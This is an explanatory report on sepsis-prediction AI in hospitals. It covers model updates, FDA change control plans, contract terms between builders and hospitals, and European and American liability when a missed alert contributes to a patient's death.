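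Real hospitals seldom know the number of cases prevented. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured how much earlier version 2 recognized cases than clinicians did, using the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test as the time of clinician recognition. Among the cases that the model caught, its median lead ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. Switching the model off would lose that lead, which could matter more at Michigan, even though the model's AUROC was the lowest of the four sites there. But the lead helps only if staff use it, and the study did not test whether patients benefited.

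A hospital also has to plan for the hours after it switches the model off. Nurses who have relied on an alert for years may have stopped screening patients by hand. The hospital can keep a paper checklist and practise using it, as it does to prepare for a failure of the record system. It should also keep the model running silently if it can, because without those scores it can't show that a repair has worked.

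### When the builder's update causes the fault

An update can cause a failure in a hospital where nothing else has changed. Michigan used a threshold of 6 for version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, but with version 2, even a threshold of 9 flagged 21% of encounters at Mass General Brigham. A hospital that switched versions and kept a threshold of 6 could therefore expect to flag more than a fifth of its patients, even though version 2 ranks patients better.

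The safest way to install an update is to run both versions on the same patients. The four health systems did this by keeping version 1 running silently after the switch, but a hospital can also run the new version silently before switching. Even before outcomes are known, it can count the patients whom only one version flags and ask clinicians to read a sample of their records. Many organisations kept using version 1 long after version 2 came out, so an old version can remain usable for years if the builder supports it.

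Hosted general-purpose models are harder to control. A hospital might buy a tool that summarises patients' records by sending them to a large language model on another company's computers. The tool's seller is itself a customer of the model's developer, which may change the model without altering anything the hospital can see. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) adds that such a system can also change when somebody edits its instructions, its tools or the record templates it reads. If the hospital uses a second AI model to grade the summaries, that model can change too, so a drop in the grades might mean that the summaries got worse or that the grading became stricter.

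The paper recommends two kinds of test. A fixed set of old cases that clinicians have already graded shows whether known failures have returned and whether the judge still grades those cases as before. Because the fixed set doesn't cover new kinds of patients, clinicians also need to review fresh cases, including outputs that the judge rejected. The hospital or the seller can run the fixed set every day at little cost. But neither can go back to the old model if its developer has withdrawn it, so the seller should find out how long each version will stay available before building a clinical product on it.

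Paragon Health Institute, an American health-policy organisation, proposes retesting AI devices periodically without showing the hospital the code or the manufacturer the patient data. The retests would become less frequent as a device proved stable. That would save work, but an update should restart the schedule, because the earlier results came from a different version.

### Agreeing changes in advance

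American medical device law used to slow repairs. The FDA reviews a device as it stands at one point in time, and the manufacturer generally has to make a new submission before changing it significantly. This discourages careless updates, but it can also keep a model in use after its maker knows how to improve it.

The FDA proposed a way round this in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes in its original submission which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission if it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in August 2025.

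A plan for a sepsis alert might let the builder retrain the model once a year with the same inputs. It could require the new version to match the old one's sensitivity at each of ten test hospitals, with no more alerts per patient and no large loss of sensitivity among older patients. If the new version failed at any site, the builder would keep the old one. Adding an input or extending the alert to children would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

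The builder and the FDA agree on the plan without the hospital, which may not consider the tests adequate. The plan may require the builder to notify users of changes, but a notice helps only if it arrives early enough for the hospital to do a silent run. The plan also permits repairs without requiring them, so a builder that learns of a failure at one hospital may still decide that retraining the model for one customer isn't worth the expense.

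Yoo and Bailey, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, describe draft FDA guidance from early 2025 that urged manufacturers to monitor devices after sale, look for the causes of any decline in performance and deploy corrections promptly. A change control plan would let them make many of those corrections quickly. The FDA then asked for public comments on practical methods, due by 1 December 2025. Congress has separately told the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment.

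None of this covers the many predictive tools that the FDA does not regulate as devices. A hospital that wants a say in updates to those tools has to get the supplier to agree to it.

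## Writing the contract between builder and deployer

A contract can give a hospital rights that the law does not, such as advance notice of updates to a tool the FDA does not regulate. It can also leave the hospital paying for failures that only the builder could have prevented.

Suppose a sepsis alert caught 60% of cases when a hospital switched it on, but catches only 45% eighteen months later. The table shows what ten common contract terms would then mean for the hospital, with one version of each term favouring the builder and another favouring the deployer.

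| Term | Builder-friendly version | Deployer-friendly version |
|---|---|---|
| Performance warranty | The software works as its manual describes for 90 days. The fall comes too late for a claim. | Local accuracy stays above an agreed figure throughout the contract. The builder must repair the model or refund fees. |
| Fitness for purpose | The builder does not promise that the model suits this hospital. The hospital bears the loss. | The builder promises that the model suits named wards and patients. The hospital can claim if it does not. |
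| Duty to validate | The hospital does all the testing. A fall it failed to notice counts against it. | The builder helps test on local data. It must help explain the fall. |
| Data and logs | The hospital sees only the scores. It can show the fall but not the cause. | The hospital gets logs, version history and summaries of the training data. It can look for the cause itself. |
| Publishing results | The hospital needs the builder's consent. Other customers may never hear of the fall. | The hospital may publish its results. Other customers can check their own. |
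| Updates | The builder updates the model when it likes. An update may have caused the fall without anyone at the hospital knowing. | The builder gives 60 days' notice and keeps the old version running. The hospital can go back to it. |
| Response times | The builder makes "reasonable efforts". A repair may wait for the next release. | The builder replies in a day and offers a temporary fix in a week. Fees fall if it is late. |
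| Indemnity | The hospital covers the builder against all patients' claims, even if poor design contributed. | Each firm covers the harm it caused. They may still argue over the cause. |
| Liability cap | The builder owes at most 18 months' fees. | A higher cap applies to injuries. The hospital can recover more of its loss. |
| Suspending or leaving | The hospital can switch the alert off but must keep paying. | Fees stop while the alert is off. The hospital can leave after two failed tests. |

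Two public documents roughly match these two columns. Washington State Department of Enterprise Services' *Statewide Contract No. 23023 Electronic Health Records Solution* (2024) sets the terms on which state agencies, universities and some other organisations can buy Epic's software. A separate addendum covers Epic's predictive models and may change the general terms for a sepsis alert. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a voluntary template for public buyers.

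### What the builder promises about accuracy

Under Washington's general terms, Epic promises that its software will have no errors that materially harm the hospital's operations. The promise ends 90 days after the software goes live. The terms define an error as a reproducible failure to work substantially as the manuals describe. Epic expressly disclaims any warranty of accuracy or fitness for a particular purpose.

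A loss of accuracy fits this definition poorly. If a manual reports the AUROC at three other health systems, a lower figure in Seattle does not contradict it. The contract also excludes problems that result from the software's design, so Epic could argue that a model relying too heavily on antibiotic orders was working as designed.

If the hospital's claim succeeds but Epic does not correct the error, the hospital's only remedy is to give up the product and recover its licence fee. There may be nothing to refund, because the sample price list waives the fees for a hospital's first ten machine-learning models.

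The EU template requires much more of the supplier. The supplier must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks, and keep the system compliant until the contract ends. The buyer also helps define the intended purpose, whereas the AI Act leaves its wording to the builder. A hospital group could write "adults on the medical wards of our two hospitals", and the supplier would have to take account of that setting in its training data.

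However, the template's annex on required accuracy is blank. A hospital that doesn't fill it in is promised only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is as vague as the Act. Sanchez-Graells made a similar criticism of the 2023 version in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, warning that the clauses would carry the Act's shortcomings into public contracts.

There is little evidence on other vendors. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that 17% of AI vendors' contracts promised that the product would conform to its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for online software generally. The figures come from TermScout, a contract-certification company that Mack runs. They are not specific to health care, and Mack does not say how many AI contracts they cover. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* says that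 few agreements contain proper monitoring requirements, but this is a law firm's impression rather than a count.

### A warranty worked through

Suppose a builder promises that a model's AUROC at a hospital will stay above 0.80, and the hospital tests it every quarter. With 3,000 encounters a year and a sepsis rate of 2.2%, the hospital has about 17 cases a quarter. When patients without sepsis greatly outnumber the n patients with it, the standard error of an AUROC of A is roughly

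SE = A × √[(1 − A) / ((1 + A) × n)].

For a measured AUROC of 0.80 and 17 cases, this gives a standard error of 0.065, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.93. Mass General Brigham, with nearly 2,900 cases a quarter, would have a margin of 0.01 either way.

The contract has to state which results count as a breach. The next table compares the results of applying three rules to a good model, with a true AUROC of 0.82, and a failing one, with a true AUROC of 0.70. With the cut-offs in the second and third rules, a model with a true AUROC of exactly 0.80 would fail 5% of tests.

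| Breach if the measured AUROC is | Chance that the good model fails | Chance that the failing model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 in one quarter | 38% | 92% |
| Below 0.69 in one quarter | 2% | 46% |
| Below 0.75 over a full year | 1% | 90% |

Under the first rule, the good model has an 85% chance of failing at least one test a year, so the builder would often be held responsible for failures caused by chance. The second rule protects the builder but misses the failing model more than half the time. The third distinguishes the models much better, but it reaches 90% only when the whole year's data come from after the drop in performance.

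The choice of sepsis definition can also decide whether the model passes. At Mass General Brigham, changing the definition moved the AUROC of the same predictions by up to 0.09, so a model that scored 0.87 under the most favourable definition could score below 0.80 under the least favourable. The choice of patients matters even more. The same model could pass if the contract covered every encounter but fail if it covered only patients admitted from the emergency department. A usable warranty has to specify the definition, the time of onset, the patients and how to count repeated scores. Attaching the test code to the contract is safest.

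A model's alerts can also become much less useful while its AUROC stays at the promised level. For example, if a prevalence shift cut the hospital's sepsis rate from 6% to 3%, an alert's PPV could fall from 28% to 16% with no change in AUROC, and the builder would still have kept its promise.

A warranty of PPV would not be a fair substitute, because the builder does not control how many patients have sepsis. A better contract would have the builder promise a minimum sensitivity and specificity at an agreed threshold, and have the hospital monitor the number of alerts. If the model fails a test, the builder and hospital should first investigate together, since successful treatment can make a good model look worse. If the model is the problem, the contract could require the remedies Mack suggests, retraining or a credit against fees.

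### Access to information and notice of updates

The Washington contract makes nearly all information about how Epic's software works confidential. It also makes its own terms confidential, which helps explain why there is so little evidence about signed contracts.

Restrictions on publishing have a longer history. In 2015, Healthcare Dive reported that a POLITICO investigation of 11 hospital contracts with six large record vendors had found ten that barred providers from revealing problems with the software, including hazards to patients. RealClearHealth's *Overcoming Contractual Barriers To EHR Research* (2015) replied that lawyers who had negotiated hundreds of such contracts had seen no true ban on criticism, and that customers got into trouble only if they broke confidentiality or intellectual-property terms. Both accounts could be right, because a hospital may need to show a confidential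 screen to explain a fault.

The federal government restricted these clauses in 2020, but the American Medical Association (2025) cites a 2023 study that found the restriction had little impact. The Washington contract allows the communications that the federal rule protects, if the hospital reveals no more of Epic's confidential information than necessary. A hospital should be able to publish an AUROC without revealing code or screens. Under the EU template, a buyer can audit the supplier once a year and publish the conclusions, which could warn other customers of a failure.

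The template also gives the buyer access to logs, but real-time access is optional. Without it, the supplier doesn't have to hand over the logs it controls until the contract ends, which is too late to help a hospital investigate a fall in accuracy. By default, the supplier must also hand over its training data on request. Privacy law will often make that impossible for patient records, so a hospital should ask for summary statistics instead.

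Washington's terms give hospitals 18 months to move to each new version of Epic's software. After that, Epic can raise maintenance fees by 5%, with a further 5% every six months, or end maintenance on 90 days' notice. A builder cannot support every old version forever, and 18 months is plenty of time for a silent run. But if the silent run shows that the new version is worse for a hospital's patients, the hospital must either adopt it anyway or risk higher fees or the loss of maintenance. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that health systems negotiate notice of material changes, access to version histories and, where feasible, the ability to go back to an earlier version.

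Response times can also be long. Under the Washington warranty, Epic has until 45 days after the warranty period ends to correct a serious error, so a hospital that reports one on the day it goes live could wait 135 days. The EU template requires corrective action "immediately", which is impossible if the model has to be retrained and tested. Separate deadlines for acknowledging the problem, offering a temporary fix and finding the cause would be easier to enforce.

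### Indemnity, liability caps and leaving

Washington's general terms require the hospital, as far as the law allows, to cover Epic against patients' claims related to care, even if Epic was negligent. The exception applies only if Epic's negligence over a software error was the sole cause and the hospital's staff met all nine listed duties, including testing for accuracy. Failures due to distribution shift rarely have one cause. If the hospital bought a new lactate analyser that lowered a model's scores, the purchase would be one of the causes, so the exception would not protect the hospital even if Epic should have warned about the problem.

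ONC's *EHR Contracts* (2013) had cautioned buyers about a very similar clause 11 years earlier, warning that a hospital's insurance might not cover such a promise. It suggested a mutual indemnity in which each party pays for its own acts and omissions. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) gives the example of a contract under which the developer pays for errors in the model's output and the hospital pays for poor deployment or misuse.

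That division works well for a coding error, but less well for distribution shift, where the output may be wrong because the hospital differs from those in the training data. The builder could call this poor deployment, while the hospital could call it an error in the output. A clearer clause would assign responsibility for particular changes. The builder could answer for its updates and for conditions it knew about but did not disclose, and the hospital could answer for equipment changes it failed to report. They could share the cost of outside events such as a new infection.

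The Washington contract limits each party's total liability to the fees paid in the previous 18 months. If a hospital paid a supplier $200,000 a year on these terms, it could recover at most $300,000. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so the hospital's promise to cover patients' claims against Epic has no upper limit. Neither party can sue more than 12 months after the cause of action arose. A small hospital might need those 12 months to collect enough sepsis cases to prove its claim.

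Mack reports that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, compared with 81% of online software vendors generally, but only 38% of AI vendors capped their customers' liability. The EU template sets no cap, and its indemnities cover infringements of rights such as intellectual property and data protection, not injuries to patients. A hospital that wants the supplier to share the cost of injuries has to add its own clause.

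Switching off an alert is easier than leaving its supplier. The Washington contract lists turning off affected functions among the steps a hospital may need to take to prevent harm. Some public buyers can end the whole agreement on 90 days' notice, but they still owe any unpaid licence fees. Few hospitals would replace their record system because of one poor alert, so the right to leave puts little pressure on Epic to fix it. That right puts more pressure on a firm that sells only a sepsis model.

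### How much bargaining power hospitals have

Mello and Guha argue that hospitals are in a buyer's market because many AI developers are competing for contracts and access to patient data. In Stanford HAI's *Who’s at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, says this puts hospitals "in a great position to bargain". She advises them to make developers accept a fair share of liability and to negotiate around disclaimers that shift it to users.

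The argument is convincing for stand-alone products, which a hospital can compare and reject, but weaker for models that come with the record system, as many hospitals' models do. Washington State held a competitive procurement and still ended up with an indemnity that strongly favours Epic. This is one contract, the state may have cared more about price or data security, and individual buyers can agree different terms with Epic. Even so, a large buyer evidently does not get balanced terms automatically.

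Small hospitals have even less bargaining power. In Washington, some hospitals with fewer than 200 beds can use Epic's software through a larger neighbour's agreement. They get a system they might not be able to buy alone, but are subject to the limits the neighbour accepted. According to ONC's guide, some vendors refuse to negotiate any terms. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* describes physicians who were eager to adopt an AI service and wanted help judging whether the vendor's contract was sound.

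A small hospital may do better to ask for information than for money. A builder that refuses an uncapped indemnity may still agree to disclose its sepsis definition, give notice of updates and let the hospital publish its results, because these are small concessions. Small hospitals could also negotiate together, which would give them more bargaining power and more cases for testing a warranty.

### What a contract cannot settle

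A contract between two firms does not bind the patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* points out that a contract cannot erase duties imposed by law, so an indemnity may decide who finally pays without preventing a patient from suing the hospital. The contract's terms can still affect the patient's case. Mello and Guha describe a court that dismissed a negligence claim against a software developer partly because the licence made physicians responsible for the final decision.

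The firms also cannot put a reliable price on a shift they cannot foresee. Suppose repairing a model after a serious shift costs $500,000. If the chance of such a shift is 10% a year, the builder can cover the expected cost by adding $50,000 to the annual fee. If the chance could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, the expected cost is between $5,000 and $150,000, and a cautious builder will charge the higher price or exclude the risk. A pandemic could also affect every customer at once, so the builder could not count on fees from unaffected hospitals to pay for the others' repairs. Even without predicting the cause of a shift, the firms can still agree on who will investigate, how quickly, and whether fees stop in the meantime.

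An indemnity is also worth only what the builder and its insurer can pay. Epic had at least $10 million of professional liability insurance when it signed the Washington contract, but a start-up may have much less. Mello and Guha suggest that contracts specify a minimum level of insurance. That minimum may still be too low if the same fault affects many customers. If one faulty update led to claims of $1 million at each of 20 hospitals, a policy with a total limit of $10 million would cover half the amount claimed.

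## Who pays when a patient is harmed

If a patient dies, the family's right to compensation comes from the law on defective products and negligence, not from the firms' contract. That law differs between Europe and the United States.

Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis alert in early 2027, which the builder supplies for all adult inpatients. The hospital tests it, finds that it catches 60% of cases, and switches it on. That autumn the hospital takes over the patients of a nearby geriatric unit. The builder's training data came mostly from younger patients, in whom sepsis usually caused a fever, but older people with sepsis often have none. An 84-year-old man becomes confused and his blood pressure drops, but his temperature is normal and his score stays below the alert threshold. A doctor recognises the sepsis six hours later, and the man dies. A review finds that the model catches only 30%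 of cases among patients over 80.

The patient's family could sue the builder, the hospital or the doctor. In each case, the family has to prove both that there was a defect in the product or a failure of care and that this caused his death.

### Whether an earlier alert would have saved him

Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because many patients die of sepsis despite prompt treatment. If patients like this man have a 40% chance of dying when treatment starts six hours late and a 30% chance when it starts at once, then of 100 treated late, 40 die, but 30 of them would have died anyway. The chance that the delay caused this man's death is therefore 10 in 40, or 25%. Common-law courts generally require more than 50%, which the family could show only if the delay had more than doubled his risk of dying. Some European courts demand a higher degree of probability.

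To blame the model, the family also has to show that a sound one would have raised an alert and that staff would have acted on it. If a sound model catches 60% of such cases, staff respond promptly to 80% of its alerts, and prompt treatment would have had a 25% chance of saving the patient, then the chance that a sound model would have saved him is 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.25, or 12%.

Some American states allow a malpractice claim for the lost chance of survival itself. Here the delay cut his chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so if full damages for the death were $2 million, the family might receive $200,000.

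### Suing the builder in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for death or injury caused by a defective product even if they were careful. Under Article 4, software is a product and its developer is a manufacturer. A hospital that builds a model for its own use can also be a manufacturer, even if its services are publicly funded.

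The Directive covers products first supplied or put into use after 8 December 2026. Until the EU corrected it in May 2026, the text said "after 9 December", which left out products supplied on 9 December itself, because the 1985 directive it replaces covers only products supplied before 9 December. A sepsis alert that a hospital has been using since 2024 stays under the old rules unless a later substantial modification makes it legally a new product.

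Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, its instructions, any ability to keep learning, and the needs of the people it is meant for. The builder sold this alert for all adult inpatients, so it could have foreseen that some would be over 80. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. The preamble's example, in the text published by the Council of the EU, is a smoke alarm.

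The smoke alarm comparison only partly helps the family. People expect a smoke alarm to sound at almost every fire, but even a good sepsis alert misses many cases, so one missed patient does not prove a defect. The family's better evidence is that the model caught 60% of cases overall but only 30% among the oldest patients. The builder could reply that it warned of varying performance in the instructions and told the hospital to validate locally. But according to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, because the test is what the public at large can expect.

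A court may also treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proved defective. Copies of software are normally identical, so one family's successful claim could help many others. But if each hospital has trained the model locally, the builder can argue that the copies are no longer the same product. A family can't prove a defect merely by pointing to a better later version.

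### When the patients change after the sale

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect is due to software, or to a lack of updates needed to maintain safety, and that cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer generally keeps control if it can still supply updates, as most builders of hospital models probably can.

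This rule fits a bad update well but fits distribution shift less clearly. The builder can argue that its software was never defective, because only the hospital's patients changed. The family can answer that the alert had become unsafe and that the builder could have retrained it. The wording of Article 11(2) supports the family, because it covers any update needed for safety. The preamble helps the builder somewhat, because it discusses missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity and adds that the Directive creates no duty to provide updates. The builder's position would be much stronger if it had offered a corrected version that the hospital did not install.

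The builder could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what this builder knew. Doctors have long known that older people with sepsis may have no fever, so the defence would probably fail here. The defence would be more convincing in the first weeks of a new infection, and less so once researchers had published evidence that models were failing. Finland does not allow this defence at all, while Germany keeps it for software.

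Local training can move liability to the hospital. Under Article 8(2), whoever substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. As under the AI Act, much depends on whether the builder authorised the training. If it did not, and the change was substantial, the hospital probably becomes liable in the builder's place. The hospital can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it did not affect. That would be difficult if it had refitted a whole ensemble of decision trees, but easier if it had added only a separate display.

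Time limits matter for a model that stays in use for years. The family has three years to sue, starting when it knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and which firm is liable. Its rights generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to emerge. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, but ordinary updates do not.

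### Getting evidence from the builder

The family has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the builder holds most of the evidence about the model. If the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, Article 9 requires the court to order the builder to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The builder may also have to compile new documents. A table showing how many training patients were over 80, and how many sepsis cases the model caught among them, would be more useful than the source code.

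Article 10 then allows several presumptions, all of which the builder can try to rebut.

| What the family shows | What the court presumes | In the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| The builder withheld evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective | Useful if the builder will not release results by age |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective | Depends on device law, and later perhaps on the AI Act |
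| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | The product was defective | Unlikely, since a silent alert can look normal |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm | Promising, since late treatment is a typical result of a missed case |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | Possible, because the preamble names machine learning and medical devices as sources of difficulty |

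The presumption of causation could let a family win even if it could not meet the ordinary standard of proof. But the builder could use the same mortality figures to rebut it, by arguing that the man would probably have died anyway. It is unclear how much evidence a court will require. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on these presumptions.

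The hospital holds the rest of the evidence, including the patient's scores and the outcomes of other patients over 80. The Directive's disclosure rules apply to the parties in the case, so a family that sues only the builder has to rely on national law to get the hospital's records.

### The hospital's position in Europe

A hospital that only uses an alert is not normally liable under the Directive, which covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain. The family can still sue the hospital and the doctor for negligence under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. EU law therefore helps the family prove a claim against the builder, but not one against a hospital that failed to retest the model after taking over the geriatric unit.

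Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the family could recover everything from the builder even if the hospital was more at fault. Only fault by the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the award. If several firms are liable under the Directive, for example a start-up that made the model and a record vendor that built it into its own product, the family can recover the full amount from any of them under Article 12. No contract or national cap can limit the family's claim under the Directive.

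These rights depend on national laws, and many countries were late in passing them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the 9 December deadline, found that three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 had draft laws, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known public progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's justice ministry finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

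A directive does not by itself create duties for private companies. If a country had not implemented the Directive, its courts would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they could, and the family might have to seek compensation from the state for that failure. National versions may also differ: Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties" in the rule on presumptions, although the Directive does not expressly allow them to vary it.

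### The same death in an American court

American families sue mainly under state law. Mello and Guha screened 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, in medicine and elsewhere. None of the cases they describe concerned distribution shift, but their review dates from early 2024. The decisions still show which claims a family could bring over a sepsis alert that failed to go off.

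| Claim | What the family has to show | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability against the builder | A design defect caused the death, and in most states that a reasonable, safer design existed | The court may not accept that software is a product |
| Failure to warn against the builder | The builder did not warn of a risk it knew or should have known about | The hospital might have ignored a better warning |
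| Negligence against the hospital | The hospital did not choose, maintain or monitor the alert with reasonable care | No clear rule on when to retest |
| Malpractice against the doctor | A competent colleague would have recognised the sepsis sooner | The symptoms were unusual |

The builder's design is hard to challenge in court because the plaintiff has to show how and why the software made an error, not just that it made one. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld a claim that a confusing interface led doctors to believe they had scheduled care when they had not. Lawyers could show that fault to a jury on a screen. In the sepsis case, an expert would have to examine the training data and show that a reasonable alternative, such as including more older patients, would have produced an alert. The builder would respond that a safer design for patients over 80 might cause more false alarms among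 everyone else.

Software's legal status adds to the difficulty. In one non-medical case, a court dismissed design claims because it held that algorithms are not products. Federal law can also block state claims about certain devices that the FDA has reviewed, although it should not block claims about an alert that never went through the FDA. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no US jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products.

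A failure-to-warn claim avoids some of these problems, because the family can compare what the builder knew with what it wrote. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, which courts developed mainly for prescription drugs and devices, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The doctrine assumes that the doctor reads the warning and decides whether to use the product. But a hospital committee usually chooses a sepsis alert, and the doctor on the ward may never see its documentation. The builder would argue that it warned the right people at the hospital. The family would have a good answer if the warning said only that accuracy might vary, but the builder's tests had shown poor results in patients over 80.

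The doctor is often easier to sue than the developer. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), heart-screening software classified a young man as normal despite his family's history of congenital heart defects, and he died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial because they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law. A family suing over an alert that never fired could similarly argue that the patient's confusion and falling blood pressure should have worried the doctor, whatever the software showed.

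If the family sued the hospital, they could cite *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients alleged harm from a failure to update the software on a surgical microscope. The equivalent here would be a failure to retest the alert after a known change in the patient population. National surveys in which most hospitals reported testing their models for accuracy would support the claim, but a small independent hospital could show that most hospitals like it had not tested most of their models. Monitoring records would help the family most if staff had seen an alarm and ignored it. Choosing not to monitor would not reliably protect the hospital, because a court can also find it negligent for missing what it should have noticed.

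According to Stanford HAI's account of a talk by Mello, a poor model that nobody can explain may attract fewer lawsuits than a better, more transparent one, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. Keeping a person in the loop may also increase the hospital's legal risk, since the patient's family can then point to a human decision.

Courts and legislatures have begun to deal directly with the split between builder and deployer, though in areas other than patient injury. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that the vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent; *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues report that a 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but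 only in certain claims under the state's anti-discrimination law, so it would not decide an ordinary claim over a missed case of sepsis.

### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that a doctor can absorb legal liability by formally making the final decision, even without being able to see why the software gave its advice. Their example is a diabetes system that is less accurate for some ethnic groups. The doctor may not know this, and the system's advice may make the doctor doubt a sound judgement.

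Lawton and colleagues' legal argument concerns England and Wales, where product liability still rests on a 1987 act. Software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product under that act, and courts judge defects as of the time of supply, which excludes later updates and learning. Patients therefore find it easier to sue the doctor for negligence. The doctor's employer then pays under vicarious liability, but only after the court has found the doctor at fault. Patients can also sue the hospital for its own failures, such as poor staff training, but Lawton and colleagues consider the claim against the doctor easier to prove. Northern Ireland, however, has to implement the new EU Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, so patients there could eventually have a stronger claim against the builder than patients in England and Wales.

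The paper is an argument about incentives and legal rules, so it does not show how often courts blame doctors for faults in AI. Its main example also differs from the sepsis case, because a doctor can question a recommendation but may not notice that an alert is missing, especially after months in which the alert has usually worked. A court may still judge the doctor by what a competent colleague would have noticed at the bedside. That is reasonable if the man was plainly ill and nobody examined him. But if the hospital had cut the nurses' routine checks because it had bought the alert, that standard is less fair to the doctor, and the better claim is against the hospital.

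Lawton and colleagues suggest that software should give clinicians predictions and other information to discuss with the patient instead of a single recommendation. For sepsis, the screen could show every patient's score, with a notice when the model's training data included few patients of that age. This would give the doctor a fairer chance to catch the error, but it would also make the doctor easier to blame for ignoring the notice. Someone would also have to read the notice for every older patient on the ward.

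### Where mock jurors move the blame

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested whether ordinary people would shift blame from an AI system to the people around it. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four stories about harm involving generative AI. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. They then told participants that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

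Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Three of them first divided the fault in the same way in a story about a leaked manuscript, giving the AI 15%, but then moved that 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
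| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave all of the AI's fault to the deployer. Participant B kept the other three parties' shares in roughly the same proportions, while participant C reduced the deployer's share and moved fault towards the victim and the user. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, blame moved to the victim or the user in 73% when compared with giving the AI's whole share to the deployer, and in 27% when compared with keeping the proportions the same. The 27% figure is better evidence of a bias against the victim and the user, because spreading the AI's share proportionally is a reasonable way to remove it.

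The researchers also tested whether people adjust their findings when they know the financial consequences. They told some participants about rules under which a small change in fault could cost the victim everything or make one defendant liable for the full amount. Only 10 of these participants' 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who were not told of such a rule. In the pooled estimate, answers shifted 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

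None of this translates directly to a death from sepsis. The stories involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data, none of them in a hospital. In two of them, the researchers gave the deployer no causal role, so participants had good reason not to blame it. Participants answered alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate. The study also treated the builder and deployer as one company and left any split between them mainly to contract law. The doctor or nurse is the closest equivalent to the "user" and might receive some of the blame if the pattern holds in hospitals. A patient in a hospital bed has done much less to invite blame than the victim in the weight-loss story, who ignored a warning to see a doctor.

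### How one firm recovers from the other

The party that pays the patient's family may not bear the final cost. If the builder and the hospital are both at fault, the rules on joint liability decide how much the family can collect from each. Suppose a court awards $2 million and puts 40% of the fault on the builder and 60% on the hospital. If each pays only its own share, the family can collect $800,000 from the builder, and loses that amount if the builder is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full $2 million from the hospital, which then has to pursue the builder for the $800,000.

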